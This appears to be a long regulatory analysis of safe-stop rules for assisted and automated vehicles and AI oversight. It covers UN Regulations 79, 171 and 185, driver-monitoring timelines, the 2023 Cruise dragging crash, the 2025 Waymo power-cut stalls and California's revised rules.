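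If the nurse had not noticed the error, the software would have gone on ranking patients, and Article 14 would not have required it to stop. An automatic stop is not clearly better, though. Software that halted whenever nobody had checked its rankings for half an hour would tend to halt on the busiest nights, when staff have the least time to check or replace it. It might do less harm to keep the software running in a reduced form, marking its rankings as unchecked, moving borderline patients up the list and alerting a doctor on another ward. Engineers would call this fail-operational, and a law that required every high-risk system to stop could prevent it.

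Recruitment software is easier to stop but harder to put into a safe state. If an employer halts it after it has sorted 600 of 1,000 applications and rejected 450 of them, the other 400 applicants only have to wait, but the halt does not withdraw the 450 rejections already sent. Article 14(4)(d) lets the overseer reverse those decisions. If nobody does, the 400 get a fresh review because the software was faulty, while the applicants whom the same fault may have harmed stay rejected.

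## 2018 to 2026: safe stops in cars whose driver must supervise

Since 2024, UN vehicle regulations have required a Level 2 car to bring itself to a halt if its driver stops responding. The AI Act has no such rule for a human overseer who does nothing, although the two roles are very similar.

The stop began as an emergency function that manufacturers could choose to install. The UN set conditions for it in 2021, in its regulation on steering equipment, and made it compulsory for Level 2 cars in 2024.

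### The emergency function in Regulation No. 79

Before 2021 some cars could already steer themselves to a stop if the driver fell ill, but UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering, had no category for such systems. A 2018 revision, the 03 series of amendments, tightened the rules on automatic steering, and manufacturers could no longer get these systems approved under it. In February 2020 OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, proposed a category for emergency assistance, with a driver's health problem as its example, according to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal became the risk mitigation function.

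GlobalAutoRegs' 2021 working paper *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* defines the RMF as an emergency function that can steer the vehicle for a limited time if the driver becomes unresponsive, to bring it to a safe stop within a target area. Unlike a Level 3 car's minimal risk manoeuvre, the RMF does not take over from a system that was doing all the driving.

Japan had set requirements earlier. Its transport ministry says the UN rule builds on a Japanese guideline of 2016, the first in the world for such a function (MLIT's *リスク軽減機能(ドライバー異常時対応システム)の要件を導入します* (2022)). That guideline covered stopping in the lane, and a 2019 version added pulling over to the roadside on ordinary roads. In MLIT's *リスク軽減機能(ドライバー異常時対応システム)に関する基準（UN-R79）* (2021), the ministry sets out the main conditions in the UN rule:

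- The car monitors the driver's condition, though a person may also start the function by hand.
- It warns the driver at least five seconds before it intervenes.
- If the driver does not intervene, it slows to a standstill, braking at no more than 4 m/s².
- If it can change lanes, it does so only after confirming that the target lane is safe.

The conditions apply only to cars that have the function. A manufacturer could avoid them by leaving the function out, and this part of the regulation would then not help a driver who fainted.

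The UN's working party on automated vehicles discussed the proposal in February 2021, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021). Britain's expert saw the benefits but thought it unclear how robust the warnings and controls were. Germany's expert could accept a stop without a lane change but saw automatic lane changes as a precedent. The expert also asked whether they should be allowed for every type of vehicle and road, and how they would affect pedestrians. Norway's expert asked whether the function carried risks the working party should know about. OICA replied that zero risk did not exist, but said it knew of no critical situation or crash these systems had caused, and no police report suggesting one.

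This is weak evidence, because OICA represents the companies that sell the systems, and a police officer at a rear-end collision may be unable to tell that software stopped the car in front. The working party was also short of time, because the stricter approval rules would begin to apply on 1 September 2021. It concluded that removing the existing systems from the market would be a problem, and some delegations recorded reservations because the technical discussion was incomplete. In June 2021 seven countries voted for the amendment, none voted against it and 27 abstained.

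One of the conditions later proved hard to check, because the five-second warning must come before the intervention and it is difficult to tell when a gentle slowdown starts. France raised the problem after a case that came up in market surveillance, the checks authorities make on products already on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) describes the solution, which is to count the signal that switches on the hazard lights as the start of the intervention. That signal may come no earlier than five seconds after the warning. The working party adopted the change in September 2026, and the final vote is due in March 2027.

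### From the first warning to the stop

UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed together on a sustained basis while the driver supervises. To be approved, these systems must meet the conditions for the risk mitigation function in Regulation No. 79 and must activate that function to stop the car when the driver is unavailable.

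The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Hands count as disengaged once they are off the wheel. Eyes count as disengaged when the driver's gaze or head turns away from the areas that matter for driving. The manufacturer defines these areas, which may not include the dashboard.

Above 10 km/h, the warnings escalate as follows. The times are the latest the regulation permits, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

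| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road or hold the wheel | 5 s | 5 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s |
| Alert telling the driver to take direct control | 13 s | No separate deadline |
| Stopping function starts | 18 s | 25 s |

If the car can confirm that the driver is still looking at the road, it may delay the request to hold the wheel by up to five seconds. The stop then begins within 30 seconds. Manufacturers may also skip steps, start later in the sequence or hold back a warning while another is active.

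If the driver of a Level 2 car loses consciousness at 100 km/h, the car may travel 500 metres before it begins to stop. This delay is much shorter than at Level 3, where an unconscious driver may go unnoticed for most of a minute. But a Level 3 system can drive safely on its own in the meantime, whereas a Level 2 system may fail to recognise a hazard when nobody else is watching the road.

The driver can end the warnings quite easily. Putting a hand on the wheel ends the request to hold it. Looking back at the road for a fifth of a second can count as visual re-engagement, although the regulation requires a longer look if the situation calls for one. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away. A driver reading messages could otherwise reset the warning timer every few seconds.

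Some drivers who need the stop may not trigger the sequence. If the camera cannot determine where the eyes are looking, the system may use head position instead, so a driver who falls asleep upright with a hand resting on the wheel could look engaged. To address this, the regulation has a separate requirement for drivers who have given no input for a prolonged period. The system must have a way to assess whether they are disengaged, for instance by checking for drowsiness, and must take "appropriate countermeasures". The regulation sets no time limit for this check and doesn't specify the countermeasures.

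### Where the car stops, and who may use the system again

The regulation requires a "safe stop", but where the car may stop depends on its features. If the car offers lane changes that the driver confirms or that the system starts itself, the stopping function must also be able to change lanes on a highway, and must move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where this is possible and safe. A car without such a feature may stop in its lane, even from motorway speed. The UN lane-keeping regulation is stricter, since it has allowed speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the stop.

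The duty to change lanes does not apply on other roads. Regulation No. 171 also permits assistance on city streets and country roads, so a car could stop just beyond a bend on a two-way road with one lane in each direction.

Once the car has begun the stopping procedure more than once, the manufacturer must prevent the driver from activating the system again until the next engine start. A stop that the driver interrupts by waking up also counts, because the rule refers to the start of the procedure. After a single stop, a Level 2 driver may reactivate the system without restarting the car, but a Level 3 driver may not. The stricter rule seems to fit Level 2 at least as well, because a Level 2 system needs supervision, while a Level 3 system can manage for a while if the driver dozes off.

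### Limits and faults without a stop

Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 2 system that reaches one of its limits does not stop the car if the driver fails to take over. When it detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver, go into stand-by and withdraw its assistance in a way the driver can control. After a fault, it must warn the driver and safely end the affected assistance, gradually where possible.

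All of this assumes a driver who is ready to steer. If the driver faints and the lane markings disappear six seconds later, the system has not yet determined that the driver is unavailable, but it has reached a limit and may begin to withdraw its assistance. UNECE partly addresses this case by requiring the system to avoid a sudden loss of steering support if a front wheel starts to drift across a lane marking and nobody is steering. The system must keep assisting as far as possible, but how far depends on the manufacturer's safety concept, and a car that can no longer detect its lane may not be able to help much.

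The system may not begin a lane change while it is warning a disengaged driver, and if a driver does not confirm a proposed lane change, the car stays in its lane. The original text does not say what should happen if the driver becomes disengaged halfway through a lane change. In April 2026 a UN task force proposed that manufacturers describe this in their safety concept (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

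### Hands-free driving

Later amendments give the driver less to do. The 01 series allows systems to start manoeuvres by themselves and lets some omit the request to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). In January 2026 the working party adopted a draft 02 series that extends both features. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest, because hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

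The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation in Brussels, was more critical. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) calls the resulting cars risky "Level 2++" technology. It describes cars that overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads, including in towns.

Without requests to hold the wheel, the safe stop depends mostly on the camera that watches the driver's face. If a driver faces the road for ten minutes while thinking about something else, neither the warnings nor the stop will begin. A request to hold the wheel wouldn't prove attention either, but it would at least require the driver to do something.

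The rules for the stop itself are also still changing. A March 2026 draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would revise the 01 series' requirements for detecting disengagement and responding to an unavailable driver.

### China, the United States and the cars themselves

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it calls combined driver assistance. Like Regulation No. 171, the draft requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and to act if the driver does not respond to warnings. A mandatory standard would matter a lot in China because manufacturers there have competed to sell advanced Level 2 systems to ordinary buyers.

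In the United States, no federal rule requires a Level 2 car to stop for an unresponsive driver. Manufacturers self-certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the road safety agency, NHTSA, can demand a recall if a car has a safety defect. It used this power over Tesla's Autopilot. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy added warnings and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. A recall can reach millions of cars through a software update, but it comes after the cars are on the road and applies only to the manufacturer that issues it.

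Manufacturers have built safe stops into their cars although no federal rule requires them to. According to Tesla's manual, if the driver ignores the warnings, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a complete stop. General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise, also brakes to a stop and contacts the company's emergency service. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems in March 2024 and found 11 of them poor. The rating covers driver monitoring, warnings and emergency procedures together, so a car with a poor rating may still stop. The results suggest, however, that many cars were slow to notice the inattention that should lead to a stop.

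### A responsible driver who is absent

UNECE states that with driver assistance "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". But the same regulation requires a Level 2 system to brake, and in some cars to change lanes, when the driver is unable to do so.

The introduction to the regulation explains the stop as a guard against overreliance. The better a system works, the more its driver trusts it and the less closely they supervise it, "even to the point of confusing the system with fully automated driving". Manufacturers must therefore anticipate misuse, check that the driver stays involved and have the car stop if warnings fail. The introduction also describes a "failsafe response" for drivers who cannot confirm that they are involved, including because of sudden illness. On this account, the car stops because its driver is no longer involved, without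 itself becoming the driver.

This is coherent as a rule about who is in charge. It also fits the SAE standard, under which a controlled stop by a function outside the driving system does not raise a car's level of automation. It is less convincing as an explanation of how the stop stays safe. UNECE concedes that these systems may fail to recognise some conditions and may not follow every country's traffic rules, and it treats the driver's continued involvement as making up for the latter. During the stop the driver is not involved, so the system has to find a gap in the next lane, or choose a place to halt, without the supervision that justified its limited abilities.

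Regulation No. 171 does not settle who pays if the stop goes wrong, because it sets requirements for vehicles, not drivers. If a car with an unconscious driver moves towards the emergency lane and hits a motorcyclist its sensors missed, national law determines who is liable. Whatever the regulation says about responsibility, a court may find it hard to blame a driver for fainting without warning, and would probably then examine how well the manufacturer had designed the lane change.

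## 2023 to 2025: stops that caused harm

Driverless taxis in San Francisco have shown that a car can do more harm by pulling over or standing still than by driving on, contrary to the assumption behind the rules on safe stops. In 2023 a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the street while pulling over. During a power cut in 2025, robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times, and a few obstructed emergency crews.

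### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco without continuous remote supervision of each car. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators afterwards, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both investigations. Koopman researches self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University and had no outside funding for the paper.

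The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal, while the robotaxi and a Nissan beside it accelerate towards her |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without having braked |
| −0.8 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
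| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, having only just begun to brake |
| 0.2 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 s | The system responds to a slipping wheel by slowing the car down |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

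The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h. It stopped because her trapped body made the wheel slip; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

Pulling over was the car's minimal risk manoeuvre. The collision detection system had wrongly registered a side impact, and after a minor side impact the roadside is usually a better place to stop than the lane. The car also stopped before it began the manoeuvre, which is the order the EU regulation sets after an accident. The manoeuvre was dangerous because the car had misidentified the collision.

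The car's body hid the pedestrian from much of its laser sensing, and the software had lost track of her before the impact. But a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a self-check that tests only for broken parts would not have detected a problem.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to intervene. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. He also thinks the car should know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*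 (2024), waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

It is unclear why the designers left out such a wait. Koopman conjectures that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged the designers to have the car clear the lane quickly.

### The hours and months after the crash

A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Responders used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. Cruise first classified the crash as minor and took two hours to raise the classification.

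By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the whole event. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

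Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. Its chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service, which never resumed.

Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down, so these consequences are weak evidence of how regulators judged the manoeuvre itself. Quinn Emanuel's report on that disclosure has limits. The firm worked for both Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith, a law professor who writes on automated driving, noticed that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions (Smith 2024). The technical timeline is more reliable because it comes mostly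 from the car's recorded data, although Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places.

### Whether to stay in the lane or move

The Cruise crash does not show that cars should always stay where they first stop. The risk of standing in a live lane grows with time. If *f* vehicles arrive per minute, each has a chance *p* of hitting the car, and the car stands there for *t* minutes, then the expected number of collisions is

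*f × p × t*.

Moving to the roadside is worthwhile if the risk of the move, plus the smaller risk of standing at the roadside, is below the risk of staying in the lane. Suppose ten vehicles arrive per minute and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision (both figures are invented). Forty minutes in the lane then carries a risk of 0.4%, while five seconds carries about 0.0008%. A short wait after a crash on a city street therefore adds very little risk, and it gives remote staff time to connect and look. On a dark motorway the chance of a collision per vehicle, *p*, is much higher, so even a short wait is harder to justify.

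Crash records give some idea of how often other vehicles run into automated ones, but they don't provide a value for *p*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* that found 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figure does not separate cars that had made a safe stop from cars that were braking normally or waiting at a red light, or compare stops in the lane with stops on the shoulder.

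Some of the harm came from abrupt braking. NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, investigated Cruise after its cars braked unnecessarily hard and other vehicles ran into them. It closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall. A safe stop that begins gently avoids some of this risk.

A useful comparison of stopping places would need the location of each stop, the speed of the road, how long the car stood there and whether anything hit it. California has begun to collect some of this data.

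### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that videos showed several of the cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

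The California State Assembly counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in its account of a hearing in March 2026, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the fleet had about 1,000 cars, so this is probably the number of stops. People had to retrieve the car by hand in at least 63 of the stops, about 4%, so most cars eventually moved without anyone coming to fetch them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. It said that most active trips had ended normally before the cars returned to their depots or pulled over.

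The cars had requested help from remote staff and then waited. According to Hoodline (2025), Waymo's cars send these "confirmation checks" when they are uncertain how to proceed, and the dark traffic lights produced a backlog of them. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

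Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose each of 1,000 cars normally asks for help once every five hours, and each request takes a remote worker one minute. Four workers can handle this. If every car now asks twice an hour, 2,000 requests arrive per hour, and even 20 workers can answer only 1,200. After an hour, 800 requests are waiting, and the next car to ask has to wait 40 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.

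Remote assistance reduces staffing only if the cars request help at different times. A power cut, an earthquake or a network failure makes them all request it at once, and losing the network can also block the replies. Under German law, cars waiting for the Technical Supervision could queue in the same way.

The same design, in which the car waits for a human, would have protected the pedestrian in 2023. After a collision, the car should stay put even if nobody answers, because moving could kill somebody. But at a dark traffic light, it needs a way to get out of the junction by itself when the answer is late. Waymo told the city that it had since adjusted its driving system, trained its emergency hotline staff and introduced a way to rank urgent requests.

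### Cars in the way of emergency crews

During the power cut, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. First responders removed at least two cars themselves, which both the city and Waymo agreed they should not have to do.

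San Francisco had complained about such stops for years. In January 2023 the city's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city, citing emergency calls about robotaxis that obstructed traffic for minutes to hours. By August 2023 city officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That month Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise then halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

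In 2023, activists also caused stops deliberately by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis. If a car stops whenever it cannot interpret its surroundings, anyone with a traffic cone can use it to block a lane.

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped across a road in Austin, Texas, and blocked responders to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) describes the footage.

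These cases are few compared with the number of journeys. By September 2025 Waymo was carrying about 1.37 million passengers a month in California. The reported stops are probably an undercount, because many happened late at night with few witnesses, and most people would not call the emergency number about a stationary car. A rate per journey also understates the problem, because a ten-minute stop that is a nuisance on a quiet street may be fatal to a patient if it blocks an ambulance. The counts record how long responders had to wait, but not what happened to the patients.

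### What regulators changed

California's 2018 rules already used the term "minimal risk condition". A 2024 state law added duties towards emergency crews, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) completed a wider revision on 28 April 2026. The definition in the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* closely follows the SAE standard and does not specify where the car should stop.

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer applying for a permit to describe how a Level 4 or 5 car will come to a complete controlled stop after a dangerous system failure. The same applies to a Level 3 car whose driver does not or cannot take over. The description must cover moving the car a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". Unlike the UN lane-keeping regulation, this provision sets no ten-second wait or braking limit, so the manufacturer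 proposes the details and the DMV reviews them.

The revised rules cover the period after the stop in more detail. For a driverless car, the manufacturer must explain what its staff will do once the car has reached a minimal risk condition, including when the communication link fails. It must also describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, although the provision sets no minimum. From July 2026, remote staff must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also direct a company by message to keep its fleet out of an area.

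Remote assistants must be able to stop a car in its path and keep it from doing anything further on its own. In the Cruise crash, this ability could at best have shortened the dragging, because the car was already moving when the staff connected. It also helps only if someone uses it, whereas Koopman's proposal would make the car wait by default.

Companies must now report "immobilizations", including the road's speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. The term covers only stops in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for a confirmation and then drives on by itself does not seem to count. If so, most of the 1,593 stops in the power cut would not appear in the reports.

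The DMV could previously only leave a permit alone, suspend it or revoke it. It can now also reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice has no specified penalty, according to the Assembly paper.

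Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, and companies there will need a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). At the federal level, NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026).

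## 2026: the UN rules and the mitigated risk condition

The UN's lane-keeping regulation covers one function on motorways, and Germany's and California's rules on driverless vehicles apply only within their own borders. At its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a draft UN Regulation No. 185. They cover both systems that hand the driving back to a person and systems that never do. Both use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle is in at the end of its safe stop.

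### Two treaties, two texts

The World Forum wrote two texts because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in the 1958 Agreement, which recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the parties that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. It would take effect on the day of its adoption, except in countries that had objected or announced that they would not apply it yet.

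The United States belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which produces global technical regulations. NHTSA, the road safety agency, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that once a regulation is produced, each member should start adopting all or part of it into its national rules, or tell the World Forum in writing why it cannot. Manufacturers therefore have no duties under Global Technical Regulation No. 26 until a country adopts it. China's representative said in January 2026 that her country had based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions.

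The new rules rely less on fixed tests than the lane-keeping regulation does. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe where the manufacturer intends it to operate. The manufacturer therefore explains how its vehicle will stop safely, and assessors judge the explanation. The same rules can then apply to a robotaxi and a motorway lorry, which need very different stops, but comparing different manufacturers' stops becomes harder.

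### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The UN's experts had already argued about the adjective by 2020, when they chose "minimal" over "minimum" risk manoeuvre because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solution (GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020)). A February 2025 paper then proposed the term "mitigated risk condition" (GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a list of the drafting documents). In May 2026 the drafters were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in the annexes with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

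The ambiguity of "minimal" probably helps explain the change, since the word could refer to either the attainable or the expected condition distinguished in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society post. "Mitigated" implies only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, which describes many stops more accurately.

The mitigated risk condition is also a weaker standard, because almost any stop reduces the risk for a car that can no longer detect the road. Its precise definition isn't settled either, and is on Britain's September 2026 list of open questions, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

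Under the guidance being prepared for the rules, a vehicle might, for example, end up in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2026 Canada proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. The system would then need at least a way of choosing between the lane and the shoulder, whereas a system that only has to reach some acceptable state could always brake in its lane.

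The global regulation contains a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters removed the square brackets around it, which mark undecided wording, in May 2026. In the lane-keeping regulation, the same figure is the rate that braking during a safe stop should not exceed. In the global regulation, it appears in a table in the annex on scenarios and driving competencies, so it may serve more as a benchmark for particular situations than as a general limit. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 24 metres, which is comfortable enough for someone wearing a seat belt but could knock over passengers standing in a bus.

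### Checking the fallback user

The new rules distinguish systems that have a fallback user from systems that do not. A fallback user is a person who must be ready to take over when the system asks, as in a Level 3 car. UN papers label the two types ADSF-1 and ADSF-2.

A system with a fallback user has to assess whether that person is available. Under the adopted text, it also has to assess at a handover whether they are "suitably engaged", based on contact with the steering wheel and where they are looking.

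In spring 2026 the drafting group accepted a proposal that divides the area relevant to driving into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. How many zones the user must look at depends on the system and the situation. Someone taking over in a slow queue may need to look only through the windscreen, but someone who has to change lanes immediately also needs to use the mirrors, which drivers in the 2020 motorway experiments checked too little.

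In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a stricter test, under which the user must be physically able to operate the controls and must have responded appropriately to the handover. The second condition comes closest to measuring whether the user understands what is happening. For example, a steering correction that follows a bend shows that the user has seen it.

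Manufacturers also have to test the fallback with people. In April 2026, the European Commission suggested that test users should reflect the system's likely users and should not all be engineers. It encouraged manufacturers to explain the number of participants with calculations. However, it removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on testing the fallback response, where "sufficient" testing now refers to the scope of the tests.

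Failures to respond may be rare, so user tests of ordinary size reveal little about how often they happen. If one user in 1,000 does not respond, a test with 50 users has about a 5% chance of including one who doesn't. The manufacturer would need about 3,000 users to raise that chance to 95%.

### When the fallback user does not respond

Britain lists a failed handover to the fallback user as a reason for a mitigated risk condition, along with collisions, faults, leaving the operating domain and remote termination, in which someone outside the vehicle disables the system. But Canada, the three European countries and the Transport Safety Council consider the wording too loose and proposed several amendments for a drafting session that began on 6 October 2026. If the UN adopted all of them, a handover would work as follows.

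1. **Advance notice.** The system may tell the user to prepare. This notice does not count as the start of the handover.
2. **Start.** The system gives a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and continues until the handover ends. It suspends activities that the vehicle offers only during automated driving, such as films on the built-in screen, but not music or navigation.
3. **Escalation.** If the user does not start to re-engage within the expected time, the warnings become stronger or more frequent. They include something the user can feel if an immediate response is necessary.
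4. **Transfer.** The system gives up control gradually as the user takes it, and may increase its control again if the vehicle begins to behave unsafely.
5. **Stop.** If the time runs out and the user is not suitably engaged, the system ends the handover, falls back to a mitigated risk condition and tells the user why. If the user had asked for the handover, it may simply go on driving.

The fourth step would address a weakness of the lane-keeping regulation, under which a driver who takes the wheel in confusion regains control. But a driver who swerves suddenly may have seen something that the system missed, and the system would then resist the manoeuvre that avoids the crash. The proposal depends on the system distinguishing unsafe movements from urgent ones.

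Another amendment would require a system with a fallback user to skip the handover and fall back directly if there is not enough time for a safe transition. Suppose a car at 100 km/h detects a flooded section of road 150 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 96 metres to stop, so it must start braking in under two seconds, which is too soon for a user who has been reading a book to take over safely. If the car waited ten seconds at full speed before braking, it would travel about 374 metres.

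### Vehicles with no fallback user

A vehicle without a fallback user has to reach the mitigated risk condition without a person's help, even if it carries people. A draft of the guidance implied that such vehicles could meet a lower standard for the stop. In April 2026 SAE, the engineers' association, objected that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operating domain (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)).

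If anything, the stop matters more when there is no fallback user, because an empty robotaxi stays where it is until the system recovers or somebody fetches it, whereas a Level 3 driver who has slept through the warnings can wake up and move the car off the carriageway. The drafters had also explained how the fallbacks of the two types of system would differ, but experts recommended in April that the explanation be dropped because the group had not fully explored the differences.

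Some systems without a fallback user still let people drive when they want to. Another of the autumn proposals would allow such a system to begin a handover only if it could assess the person as available to drive. The sponsors feared that the current wording could oblige the system to start a handover whenever a user asked. A drunk passenger, for example, should probably not be able to take over from a vehicle that can drive itself home.

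Remote staff can also fail to respond when a vehicle needs them. In October 2026 Britain proposed separate categories for remote termination, fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. Under remote assistance, staff supply information while the system keeps driving. Britain also suggested that new requirements might cover what the system does when the remote support it expects does not arrive. San Francisco's power cut showed why this is necessary, since cars there waited in the road for replies from overloaded staff. The UN has listed remote assistance, connectivity and the mitigated risk condition for its next phase of work.

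### Falling back to assisted driving

In December 2025 Germany and Britain proposed allowing an automated driving system to fall back to Level 2 assisted driving. By May 2026 the drafting group had moved this transition to its list of topics for later work.

There is a reasonable case for the idea, because a driver who has just looked up from a screen might cope better if the car kept steering for a while than if all its support faded out. A car at the limit of its automated driving may also be well within the range of its assistance functions. But the driver might not notice that they now have to supervise the car. The lane-keeping regulation avoids this confusion by banning the switch from automated driving to assistance.

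Assisted driving is a poor fallback for a driver who hasn't responded, because it depends on the driver's supervision. If a car waited ten seconds and then switched to a Level 2 system, that system might take up to 18 more seconds to start stopping the car if the driver was not watching the road. At 100 km/h the car would cover almost 780 metres in those 28 seconds, part of it with nobody responsible for noticing hazards. A rule could prevent this by allowing the switch only after the driver had shown they were paying attention, but the car would still need to stop safely for drivers who never did.

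### When a bad stop counts as a failure

Manufacturers must report when a system fails to achieve a necessary mitigated risk condition. SAE argued in April 2026 that this reporting requirement does not cover a system that completes its stop in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. SAE also read the requirement as excluding conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

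On that reading, the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over would not have had a reportable failure to reach its end state, since it did come to rest. The collision itself would presumably have been reportable. A stop just beyond a blind bend might not appear in any report if every driver braked in time, though regulators could learn from such a near miss.

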